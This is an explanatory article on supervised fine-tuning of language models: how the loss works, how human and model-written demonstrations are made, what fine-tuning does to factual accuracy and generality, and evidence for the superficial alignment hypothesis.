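# Supervised fine-tuning of language models on human-annotated data, and its cost in generality

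## What supervised fine-tuning is and what it means for a model to stay general

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a language model on examples of the responses its developers want. Each example, or demonstration, pairs a prompt with a response, and training raises the probability the model assigns to that response. People wrote most of the demonstrations for OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022; newer datasets come largely from other models. SFT can turn a general text predictor into an assistant, or into a specialist in one task such as translation, but it can also narrow the range of tasks the model does well.

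Supervised fine-tuning usually starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text in a large corpus. Given a question, a base model may continue the text instead of answering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, while a fine-tuned model answers that the capital is Paris. The book also gives an example using Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024. Given the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the base version names George W. Bush and then continues with governors of Florida, executive orders and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

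Both versions had the fact, so they differ mostly in how they respond to a prompt. Researchers often get base models to answer test questions by showing them the format first. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), for instance, describes a test protocol that puts three question-and-answer pairs before each question, because base models do not reliably follow a bare instruction. Fine-tuning makes the answering format the default, and it can do so quickly. In an exercise Lambert sets for readers, a one-billion-parameter base model at first rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred training steps it gives concise answers that end where they should.

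### How a conversation becomes training data

A language model processes and generates tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The prompt is everything before the response, including the user's message, any earlier turns, and sometimes a system message with standing instructions from the developer. A chat template arranges this into one sequence, with special tokens that mark who is speaking and where each turn starts and ends. The prompt ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model then generates tokens until it produces an end marker.

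A base model has to learn these markers, and the timing matters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose data and code are all public. In one experiment, the team put chat-formatted data with special tokens into a late stage of base training. The model began to emit the markers in its ordinary output, and its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. With the same template written in ordinary text, the score was 46.02. The team attributes the drop mainly to answer parsing, because the stray markers interfered with the software that extracts answers for grading. The score of zero did not mean that the model had forgotten arithmetic, and many reported losses after fine-tuning should be read with the same caution.

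During SFT the model processes the whole sequence, but the training software normally scores only its predictions of response tokens. This is called loss masking, and it gives the model direct practice at answering users but not at writing their questions. In conversations with several assistant turns, the model can learn from all of them or only the last. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes both options. The version of Mellum 2 that answers directly learns from every assistant turn, while the version that writes out a chain of thought (intermediate reasoning before the answer) learns only from the final turn and its reasoning.

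It is less clear whether full masking is the best choice. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) trained 525 models across five base models and three datasets, varying the loss weights on prompt tokens and response tokens between 0 and 1. The standard setting (0 for the prompt, 1 for the response) never gave the best average score in any of the 15 pairings of model and dataset. This is weak evidence against it, because each pairing had 35 settings, and if all were equally good, the standard one would be expected to come first in fewer than one of the 15 pairings. The best settings beat it by a relative 6.55 percent on average, but some of that must come from choosing them on the same benchmarks used to score them. A few gaps are too large to explain this way, such as 53.24 for the standard setting against 64.02 for the best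 one with Mistral-7B on one dataset.

### The loss and its gradient

For a prompt $x$ and a response of $T$ tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$, the SFT loss is the negative log-probability of the response:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to the demonstrated token, given the prompt and the demonstrated tokens before it. The model's own predictions never enter the context during training. Even if the model would have chosen a different second word, it predicts the third from the prompt and the demonstrator's first two words.

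Take a response of three tokens to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8:

| Response token | Probability $p$ | Loss, $-\ln p$ | Gradient on its logit, $p - 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.50 |
| Second | 0.25 | 1.39 | −0.75 |
| Third | 0.80 | 0.22 | −0.20 |

The probability of the whole response is the product of the three, 0.1, so the loss is $-\ln 0.1$, or 2.30 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which is 0.77 per token. Training code often uses a per-token average. Chatterjee and colleagues divide the summed loss by the number of response tokens in the whole dataset, so a 300-token response has a hundred times the weight of a three-token response.

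The last column of the table shows how strongly training pushes at each position. A model computes a raw score, or logit, $z_k$ for every token $k$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities $p_k$ by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss at one position is therefore $-z_y + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, where $z_y$ is the logit of the demonstrated token. Its derivative is $p_y - 1$ with respect to $z_y$ and $p_k$ with respect to the logit of any other token $k$. Training moves against the gradient, so the demonstrated token's logit rises and all the others fall. The second token in the example gets the strongest push because its probability is only 0.25, while the third gets little because its probability is already high.

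This rule counts every alternative as wrong, including a good paraphrase. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, describe the standard loss as training towards a target that puts probability 1 on the observed token and 0 on everything else. They point out that a demonstrated token is rarely the only valid continuation. The model may give that token a low probability because it lacks some knowledge the demonstration supplies, or only because the demonstrator phrased things differently, and the gradient is the same in both cases.

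The standard loss pushes hardest on tokens the model finds unlikely. This is useful when the material is new, so how much it matters seems to depend on what the model already knows. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compares the standard loss with an alternative, $1 - p$, which has almost no push on very unlikely tokens. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with heavy mathematical pretraining, was fine-tuned on worked solutions, its average over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 20.23 to 22.67 with the standard loss and to 36.51 with the alternative. The two losses performed about equally on medical reasoning. The standard loss did better on puzzles in figfonts (lettering drawn with keyboard characters), where the models initially gave the demonstrated tokens a probability of around 0.01.

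A few settings control how far training goes, including the number of epochs and the learning rate. An epoch is one full pass through the dataset. Chatterjee and colleagues trained for five epochs on a set of 1,000 examples but only one on a set of 150,000. The learning rate scales the size of each update. According to Lambert, it is typically ten to a hundred times smaller in SFT than in pretraining, because the dataset is smaller and the starting model is already capable.

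Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead freezes the original weights and approximates the change to each chosen weight matrix by a product of two much thinner matrices (*ProFit*, 2026). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an inner dimension of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

### Two uses of SFT, and its place in the sequence

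Instruction tuning is SFT on many different tasks, each stated as an instruction, and aims to make the model follow instructions it has never seen as well. Google's FLAN was an early example. Task-specific SFT trains on one task or domain to make a specialist, which is often what businesses want. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), mentions health-care questions, customer service and patent terminology, and notes that a small fine-tuned model can often beat a larger general one on its own task.

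The loss is the same in both, but the number of response tokens it covers per example can differ greatly. In the experiments of *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026), an example from the instruction dataset Alpaca contributes between a few dozen and a few hundred response tokens, while an example from a classification task contributes about two, the label and an end marker.

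SFT usually comes after pretraining and before preference training and reinforcement learning (RL). In preference training, the model learns from pairs of responses, one better than the other. In RL, the model produces responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. For the 7B version of Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.27 million examples for SFT, then 200,000 preference pairs, then roughly 105,000 prompts for RL. *WildTrace* (2026) repeats these stages on the Instruct branch of the same family, and its learning rate, which scales the size of each update, is 80 times higher for SFT than for either later stage.

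This order is a convention, and developers depart from it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with SFT, then RL, then a second round of SFT on about 800,000 samples, then more RL. Lambert describes several 2026 recipes that start with a shared SFT stage, then train separate specialist models with their own SFT and RL, and finally train one model to combine the specialists' skills.

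This makes it harder to isolate what SFT does. A released assistant has usually gone through several training stages, so comparing it with its base model measures their combined effect. The base model is also a less clean baseline than it used to be. Ettinger and colleagues added instruction and reasoning data to the later part of base training, and the average base-model score rose from 48.8 to 50.7. *FineInstructions* (2026) goes further and pretrains models on about 300 billion tokens of instructions and answers. Such "base" models have had no separate fine-tuning but may still have seen many instructions.

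### What it means for a model to stay general

Masking excludes prompt tokens from the loss, but training can still change how the model predicts them, because the same weights produce all of its predictions. Chatterjee and colleagues found that standard instruction tuning hardly changed the probability of the demonstrated responses in most of the model families they examined. It lowered the probability of the prompts, even though prompt tokens did not contribute to the loss.

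A common measure of such movement is the KL divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution is from another. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each possible token, weighted by the first distribution, so the order of the distributions matters. For example, if one model gives two words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51 nats with the even model first and 0.37 with the other first. The SFT loss at each position is itself a KL divergence, with the one-token target first and the model second. Some explanations of forgetting rely on the KL divergence between a fine-tuned model and its starting point, which measures how far training has moved the model's predictions but not whether the movement did any harm.

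For that one needs tests, and "generality" covers three different things that tests can look for.

**Retention** means keeping the abilities a model already had, and **forgetting** is a decline in those abilities. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares the style of model-written and human texts. The base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human profile overall, while the instruction-tuned version failed completely on some texts and used much the same style for all of them. Meta's tuning included more than SFT, so SFT may not be the only cause. Models can also lose abilities they gained after pretraining. In preparing *The Future of Facts* (2026), researchers trained instruction-tuned models on plain sentences that stated facts. When they left out the chat template, the models became much worse at following instructions, which they had learned from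 earlier fine-tuning.

**Transfer** means doing well on tasks outside the training examples. Researchers call a test in-domain if it resembles the fine-tuning data and out-of-domain if it does not. While choosing data for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned one test model on 100,000 reasoning examples and another on the same examples plus up to 100,000 more that gave instructions with precise, checkable constraints. The score on IFEval, which tests such instructions, rose from 35.7 to 70.4, an in-domain gain. Scores also rose out of domain, from 52.4 to 64.1 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Some of the MMLU gain may come from tidier answers that are easier to grade, but that would still be a skill carried over to a new task.

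**Wording robustness** means that a model gives the same result when someone rephrases the instruction. Instruction sensitivity measures the lack of it, as the standard deviation of a model's score across different wordings of one task. A model that scores 80, 70 and 60 on three wordings has an average of 70 and a sensitivity of about 8 points. Chatterjee and colleagues used a different index, based on 5,000 prompts and variants that kept the intent but had spelling errors, different wording or a different format. They found that models with standard instruction tuning were often more sensitive than their base models, as was the case for Llama-3-8B on all three datasets.

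A model can improve in one of these respects and get worse in another, or do both within the same one. The constraint-following data that helped the Olmo test model on MMLU coincided with a drop from 35.4 to 25.0 on a coding benchmark. Evaluation noise probably doesn't explain the drop, since repeated evaluations of finished models on a related coding test varied by less than half a point, but variation between training runs could account for part of it.

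*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found a milder split in the Qwen-3 models. Base models with at least 1.7 billion parameters did slightly better than the instruction-tuned versions at choosing "a" or "an" to fit the word that would come next. The instruction-tuned versions did much better at choosing "is" or "are" to fit a number that the model had to work out. The paper's explanation is that the first task resembles pretraining text and the second involves mathematics, a focus of instruction tuning.

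Robustness to wording can also conflict with the rest. In experiments by Chatterjee and colleagues, lowering the weight on response tokens consistently made models less sensitive to changes in the prompt, but models tended to score better on the two benchmarks of conversational quality when the weight was higher.

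## How human-written training examples are made and what models copy from them

Developers can get demonstrations from people by converting datasets that people labelled for some other purpose, or by paying or inviting people to write new responses. Most recent recipes take the prompts from people but the responses from other models.

### Turning labelled datasets into instructions

Long before chat assistants, researchers had built many labelled datasets for tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive or negative. To convert one into demonstrations, somebody writes a template with a slot for the review, a question such as "Did this critic like the film?", and a rule that turns the labels into "yes" and "no". Software then fills the slot with each review, so one template can produce thousands of demonstrations.

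*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) extended an earlier collection, Natural Instructions, to more than 1,600 tasks, each with written instructions. Researchers also use it to measure transfer to new types of task. *Differentiable Instruction Optimization for Cross-Task Generalization* (2023) follows the usual split of the collection's 876 English tasks, with 757 for training and 119, of 12 other types, for testing. P3, the collection used to train the model T0, has several templates for each dataset, so the model sees the same task worded in different ways.

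Templated examples come from academic datasets, which cover the tasks researchers study, and these are often not the tasks people bring to an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, compared three versions of GPT-3: one fine-tuned on about a million templated examples from FLAN, one on about a million from T0's data, and one on about 13,000 purpose-written demonstrations. Human judges preferred the third version in 70 percent of comparisons with the FLAN model and 73 percent with the T0 model. Classification and question answering, the main tasks in templated data, made up about 18 percent of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. The comparison favoured OpenAI's own data, since the test prompts came from its customers and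 its contractors did the judging.

A newer project, *FineInstructions*, tries to remove this mismatch by making about 18 million templates from real users' questions and filling them with material from human-written documents.

### How OpenAI made the InstructGPT demonstrations

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. In a screening test, candidates flagged text that might upset people, ranked model responses by quality and wrote responses to sensitive prompts. They also named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech. The researchers looked for 75 percent agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 on the written responses, but they made the final choice subjectively. They gave the chosen contractors training, detailed instructions and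 a chat room where researchers answered questions.

The contractors also wrote the first prompts, because customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions. They made up tasks, wrote instructions with several worked examples, and wrote prompts for uses that people had described when applying for access to GPT-3. OpenAI trained an early model on this material and let customers send it instructions through a web page. The team added some of those instructions to the contractors' prompts, after removing personal information and taking no more than 200 from each customer.

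The training set had 12,725 prompts, 11,295 from contractors and 1,430 from customers. This count overstates how much people wrote, because the team made several training prompts from one instruction by combining it with different subsets of its worked examples. The responses were also short, with a median of 18 tokens and a mean of 38 for contractors' prompts, and a mean of 88 for customers' prompts. All the responses, including those in the validation set, total only about 620,000 tokens.

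Contractors then compared the outputs of different versions of the 175-billion-parameter model. Plain GPT-3 did worst. GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt that showed it how to follow instructions did better, and the SFT model did better still. The final InstructGPT, which also went through RL based on human rankings, beat the SFT model in about 73 percent of comparisons and plain GPT-3 in 85 percent. The RL stage used rankings for another 33,000 prompts, so we cannot tell from this gap how much the SFT model would have improved if the same effort had gone into more demonstrations.

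### Open collections

In 2023, other organisations began to publish human-written demonstrations that anyone could use. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest effort, in which more than 13,500 volunteers contributed to 161,443 messages in 35 languages. The messages form trees, in which one prompt can have several replies and each reply several continuations. Only 10,968 of the 66,497 trees were complete, and most of the rest were a single unanswered prompt.

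The volunteers also checked each other's work. They gave 461,292 quality ratings, ranked competing replies and flagged spam, which the system removed automatically when several people agreed. Contributors earned points when others ranked their replies highly, and moderators had a "Trollboard" listing the users who drew the most complaints. A few very active people nevertheless wrote a large share of the dataset, and Kilcher and colleagues could not rule out that some had pasted in machine-generated text.

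Two smaller collections relied more on selecting their writers. The software company Databricks had its employees write about 15,000 examples for Dolly and told them not to use generative AI. Hugging Face published No Robots, which has 9,500 training examples. *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute's technical report on its assistant of the same name, attributes these examples to expert annotators.

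### What a model copies besides the task

Because the loss in supervised fine-tuning covers the whole response, a model learns the tone, length and phrasing of its demonstrations as well as their content, including any errors.

Some of this copying is deliberate. OpenAssistant's guidelines asked for polite, concise and friendly replies that warned about dangerous activities, and Kilcher and colleagues found that models trained on the data closely followed these guidelines. Other effects are less welcome. In a test where models continued potentially offensive text, OpenAI's SFT model was the least toxic, but judges also liked its continuations least. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that it may have written very short or degenerate text, which would fit the short demonstrations, although they did not test the connection.

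Instructions to annotators can also affect how a model responds. Given the question of what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT generated the reply that nobody could accurately predict it. The researchers had told contractors to reward humility, and they suspected that the contractors had ranked hedged answers highly as a result. The hedging probably came from the rankings used in RL, not from the demonstrations.

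Model-written data has its own quirks. The developers of OLMo 2, an earlier Allen Institute model, noticed that training on examples that mentioned a date cutoff was associated with models inventing such cutoffs and opening replies with "As an AI language model...". They removed those examples from later versions of the training data, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025).

### Facts the model does not know

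A human-written response may contain a fact the model didn't learn in pretraining. Researchers had long suspected that training on such responses teaches a model to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S base model with short factual questions, such as where a place is.

They first measured how reliably the model could recall each fact. For each question they used ten prompts with different worked examples, and with each prompt they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. A fact counted as highly known if all ten of the most likely answers were right, as maybe known if only some were, and as weakly known if only random samples were right. It counted as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, as happened for 36 percent of the questions.

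The team then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the models on questions outside the training data. The models learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when validation accuracy peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs, the models had learned few of the unknown facts, and leaving those facts out made almost no difference to test accuracy. After 50 epochs the models had learned them all, and test accuracy was substantially lower as a result. With a training set of only unknown facts, it fell from 37.5 percent at the early stopping point to 25.8 percent at the end. Accuracy on the questions the model had originally known best fell from 95.6 to 55.8 percent.

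A simple linear formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

Here $K$ and $U$ are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a fraction of the training set. If half the training set is unknown, learning that half should lower the score by about 4.2 points. The observed score fell by the same amount, from 43.0 at early stopping to 38.8 at the end of training.

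Training only on the facts best known to the model gave a score of 40.5 percent, compared with 43.6 percent for facts classed as maybe known. This difference is evidence against the view, associated with the LIMA dataset, that fine-tuning teaches little more than style.

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". At early stopping, the model answered 58.7 percent of the test questions and got 61.8 percent of those right. That is about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones per 100 questions, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong without the change. The model made far fewer errors but also did not answer some questions it would otherwise have got right.

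The 2024 study used one model and short questions. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set rose to 93 percent as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Accuracy stayed high when the training set had only known facts.

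The follow-up also suggests that new facts do most of their damage by interfering with stored facts about similar names. The 2024 study had found that the harm spread to kinds of questions that were not in the training data, and attributed this to the model picking up a habit of answering without a basis. If so, any unknown fact should do harm. Kaplan and colleagues taught models invented facts, some about realistic names and some about random identifiers. After learning that a made-up city called Bergadena was in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Facts about random identifiers caused almost no forgetting, even when there were a million of them.

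The effect looks smaller in ordinary instruction tuning. When Kaplan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 examples from the instruction dataset Alpaca, the model's factual accuracy ended only 2.6 points below where it started, though 7.4 points below the best that any of their training runs reached. The distribution of new facts may also matter. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that the overall share of new facts mattered less than whether all the facts of one type were new. It also found that adding a few known facts late in training greatly reduced hallucinations.

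### Who writes the examples now

The Tülu 3 data, from late 2024, still included substantial human contributions. The team generally kept responses written by people or by the best available models, and used GPT-4o to replace weaker ones and fill gaps. A year later, Ettinger and colleagues kept many of the same prompts for Olmo 3 Think but had models write new responses, because each response needed a chain of thought. The table compares the main sources that began with people.

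| Source | Examples in Tülu 3 | Responses | Examples in Olmo 3 Think (7B) | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (volunteers) | 7,132 | People | 6,800 | DeepSeek R1 |
| No Robots (expert annotators) | 9,500 | People | None | – |
| Aya (volunteers, many languages) | 100,000 | People | 98,597 | DeepSeek R1 |
| FLAN (templated datasets) | 89,982 | Existing labels | None | – |
| WildChat (real users' prompts) | 100,000 | GPT-4 | 83,054 | DeepSeek R1 |
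| Whole dataset | 939,344 | Mixed | 2,268,468 | Almost all models |

OpenAssistant, No Robots and Aya together make up about 12 percent of the examples in Tülu 3, and including FLAN brings the human share to about 22 percent. The human share of response tokens is probably lower, since many templated answers are only a few words long. For Olmo 3 Think, the human share of responses is close to zero. The version of Olmo 3 that answers without a chain of thought has about 2.1 million SFT examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reuses that dataset and lists 7,132 examples from OpenAssistant and 69 "hardcoded" ones.

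Recipes from 2026 also rely heavily on models to produce training data. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a mix of public data, human-written prompts and synthetic instructions from stronger models. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a dataset drawn mainly from NVIDIA's Nemotron collections, plus other collected and synthetic data. For multi-step tasks, its developers used a preliminary model to find the decisions that had led to failure, then generated similar cases with corrected actions.

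People now contribute more through prompts than through responses. For one part of Tülu 3, the team wrote 33 instructions with checkable constraints, such as a required number of paragraphs. GPT-4o expanded these into 29,980 examples, using descriptions of imaginary people to vary the results. Removing all the data made from such descriptions lowered the IFEval score from 72.8 to 53.6.

Prompts from real people seem worth keeping in training data. Removing WildChat from Tülu 3's training data lowered the score on AlpacaEval, a test of conversational quality, from 12.4 to 7.5, although part of that drop may come from having less chat data overall. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) makes a more direct comparison. It pairs human instructions with responses from open models, and three different base models performed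 better after training on this data than on Magpie, a leading dataset in which models also wrote the instructions.

Software does much of the checking. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues ran generated code against tests, used programs to check that responses met constraints, and filtered out repetitive text and mentions of other developers. The researchers designed these filters, chose the mix of data and tried their own questions on candidate models.

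All of this describes developers who publish their data, and the largest companies mostly do not. According to *Tulu 3*, none of the top 50 models on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard had released its post-training data as of November 2024. These companies may pay experts to write many more responses than the public recipes suggest.

### Why model-written responses are easier to learn from, and what they cost

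Models often learn more from another model's answers than from human ones. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, fine-tuned two chat models, based on Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, on five datasets of mathematics, code and commonsense questions. In all ten pairings of model and dataset, training on GPT-4's answers led to a higher score than training on the original human ones. The gain was sometimes slight, but on one set of programming problems Mistral scored 35.4 percent with GPT-4's answers and 27.6 percent with the human ones.

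One reason GPT-4's answers work better than human ones as training data could be that GPT-4 explains its steps more fully. To test this, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 expand the human answers step by step. On commonsense questions, Mistral scored 68.0 percent after training on either the original or the expanded human answers. It scored 72.2 percent after training on GPT-4's own answers, which were little more than half as long as the expanded ones.

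The researchers favor familiarity as the explanation and measured it by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A response of three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 has a perplexity of about 2.15. Before any fine-tuning, model-written answers had much lower perplexity than human ones, even when they came from a different model. Because the SFT loss penalizes unlikely tokens most, more of the training on an unfamiliar human answer goes into matching the writer's phrasing.

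These models were from 2023, but later work supports the idea. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) describes a method that collects several responses to each instruction and keeps those closest to what the base model would write. The method improved fine-tuning on responses from the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 data. On-policy data takes this further, because the model being trained writes the responses itself.

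Model-written data is also much cheaper. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate that a human-annotated example costs $1.30 and a synthetic one costs one to two cents, so 10,000 examples cost $13,000 if they are human-annotated and $100 to $200 if they are synthetic. They spent equal budgets on each kind and trained three base models with SFT followed by preference training. On tests of helpfulness, synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget up to $1,000, but its advantage then stopped growing. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models scored higher on helpfulness than their best result with synthetic data, but none did on summarisation.

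Training on a small amount of human data could make a model worse. Qwen 2.5 7B's win rate on summaries fell from 41 percent to 20 percent after training on 230 human-annotated examples, and it took about 6,000 examples to return to 41 percent.

This study is a limited test of human writing. Its human data consists of annotators' preferences between responses that models had often written. Another model judged the results. The price of the human data is an estimate based on an older project, and the price of the synthetic data leaves out the cost of building the model that wrote the examples, an 8B version of Tülu 3 that was itself trained on human data.

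Cheap synthetic data can also be repetitive, which is why the Tülu 3 team used many imaginary people in its prompts to vary them. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that their synthetic results levelled off because every example came from the same small model. A stronger teacher does not fully remove the limit. Ettinger and colleagues found that further SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B lowered Olmo 3 Think's performance, but that Qwen3 32B's responses were useful when paired with worse ones for preference training.

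## What instruction tuning changes in a model's behaviour

Instruction tuning uses far less text than pretraining, yet it can turn a model that rambles into one that answers questions. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis as an explanation. On this view, a model gets almost all of its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and alignment (training it to act as a helpful assistant) only teaches it which formats and style to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough for alignment.

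### A thousand examples

To test this prediction, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on 1,000 examples, without RL. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and picked 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions. The prompts covered many subjects, but the responses shared the style of a helpful assistant.

Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's response as equal or better in 43 percent of comparisons with GPT-4, 46 percent with Anthropic's Claude, 58 percent with Google's Bard and 65 percent with DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with RL on human feedback. They preferred GPT-4's response in the other 57 percent of its comparisons. LIMA did better than the same base model fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

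The team then varied the training data for a smaller LLaMA model and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of its responses on a six-point scale. Using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the grade. Filtering them for quality and style raised it by about half a point, and the varied questions on Stack Exchange worked better than wikiHow's uniform "how to" questions. In a small test of conversation, adding 30 example conversations to LIMA's training data reduced failures from 15 of 42 turns to 1 of 46.

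A strong base model evidently needs few examples to become a pleasant assistant. These experiments are weaker evidence about ability, because they measured which responses people or ChatGPT preferred, not whether the model could solve problems with a known answer.

### How many tokens change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing base and tuned models token by token. The tuned model wrote a response, always taking its most likely token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the same prompt and the response so far, and checked where it ranked the tuned model's next token. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

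Across 1,000 prompts, 77.7 percent of the tokens that Llama-2-7B-chat generated were also the base model's most likely token, and 92.2 percent were among its three most likely. Many of the remaining tokens, about 8 percent and classed as shifted, were style words such as "However", "Here" and "Thank", or parts of refusals and safety warnings. Factual words were mostly unshifted. Meta had trained this model with RL as well as SFT, but the share of shifted tokens was similarly low for two models tuned with SFT alone.

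If the difference is mostly style, a prompt that demonstrates the style might have the same effect as training. Lin and colleagues wrote such a prompt, called URIAL, with general instructions and three examples. Language models graded the answers on a five-point scale. The base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, while its official SFT version averaged 4.44. The weaker Llama-2-7B scored 2.90 with a plain template and 4.33 with URIAL, while Vicuna, an SFT version of the same model, scored 4.46. The open models were weak at coding and maths with or without tuning, and the researchers thought such tasks might still need training.

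The token comparison makes the two models look more alike than they would if each wrote alone, because the base model always continues from the tuned model's text. The models' top-ranked tokens differ at 22.3 percent of positions. If these differences were evenly spread, a base model writing alone would diverge from the tuned model's response at the fourth or fifth token on average. It would probably diverge sooner, since Lin and colleagues found the largest differences near the start.

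A small share of tokens can also have a large effect on ability. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, studied RL for mathematics on the base model Qwen2.5-32B. One RL method left the probabilities almost unchanged at more than 98 percent of positions. The researchers then had the base model write solutions to competition problems, but swapped in the RL model's token wherever the two models' predictions differed strongly. Swapping about 38 tokens per solution, or 4 percent of the total, raised accuracy from 8 percent to the RL model's level of 25 percent. Swapping about 29 of the base model's tokens into the RL model's solutions removed the whole gain, although those tokens mostly looked reasonable to a human reader.

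So the share of shifted tokens is a poor measure of how superficial a change is. But the same experiments support the idea that tuning selects from what a base model can already produce. Where the RL model's predictions differed strongly from the base model's, the RL model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 90 percent of the time.

SFT changed more token positions than RL did on the same base model, and the changes occurred throughout the response. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeats Lin and colleagues' measurement on models trained for reasoning. After SFT, 78.9 percent of positions were unshifted and 5.5 percent were shifted, close to the 2023 figures for chat models, and RL again changed less. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), RL on maths mainly shifted logical words such as "But" and "So", while SFT also shifted many words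 unrelated to the task.

### Following instructions without training on them

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, removed the prompts from the LIMA data and trained base models on the responses alone, so nothing in the training showed which response belonged to which instruction. They also trained models on a single narrow task, such as writing a poem from its title. A language model then compared each resulting model with one that had ordinary instruction tuning on LIMA, where a win rate of 50 percent would mean the two were equally good.

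| Change to the base model | Win rate, Llama-2-7B | Win rate, OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA responses without prompts | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Maths word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three hand-written rules | 24.4% | Not tested |

Hewitt and colleagues checked two simpler explanations for the success of response-only training. Responses that restate the question could reveal the instruction, but slightly under 10 percent of LIMA's responses do this, and removing the restatements hardly changed the result for OLMo. The base models might also have seen instruction data in pretraining, but OLMo's developers had not deliberately included any, and OLMo's results were much like Llama's. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*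 (2024) also reports that models trained only on responses can follow instructions.

A base model seems to have already learned which responses fit which instructions. To test this, Hewitt and colleagues paired each instruction with its own response and with a response to another instruction. Llama-2-7B gave the right response a higher probability in 80.4 percent of cases before tuning and in 77.4 percent after instruction tuning. When a base model does not answer, it is probably because it gives an even higher probability to text that is not a response, such as another question. Training on any set of sensible responses could correct that.

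The results for narrow tasks are harder to explain this way, since a poem is a bad response to most requests. Yet the model trained on poems gave an ordinary prose answer when asked how US states got their names. The maths model also answered general questions normally, though it tended to end with four hash signs and a number, as its training examples did. The chess model was the exception and replied to almost everything with chess games. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because nearly all chess games open with one of a few moves.

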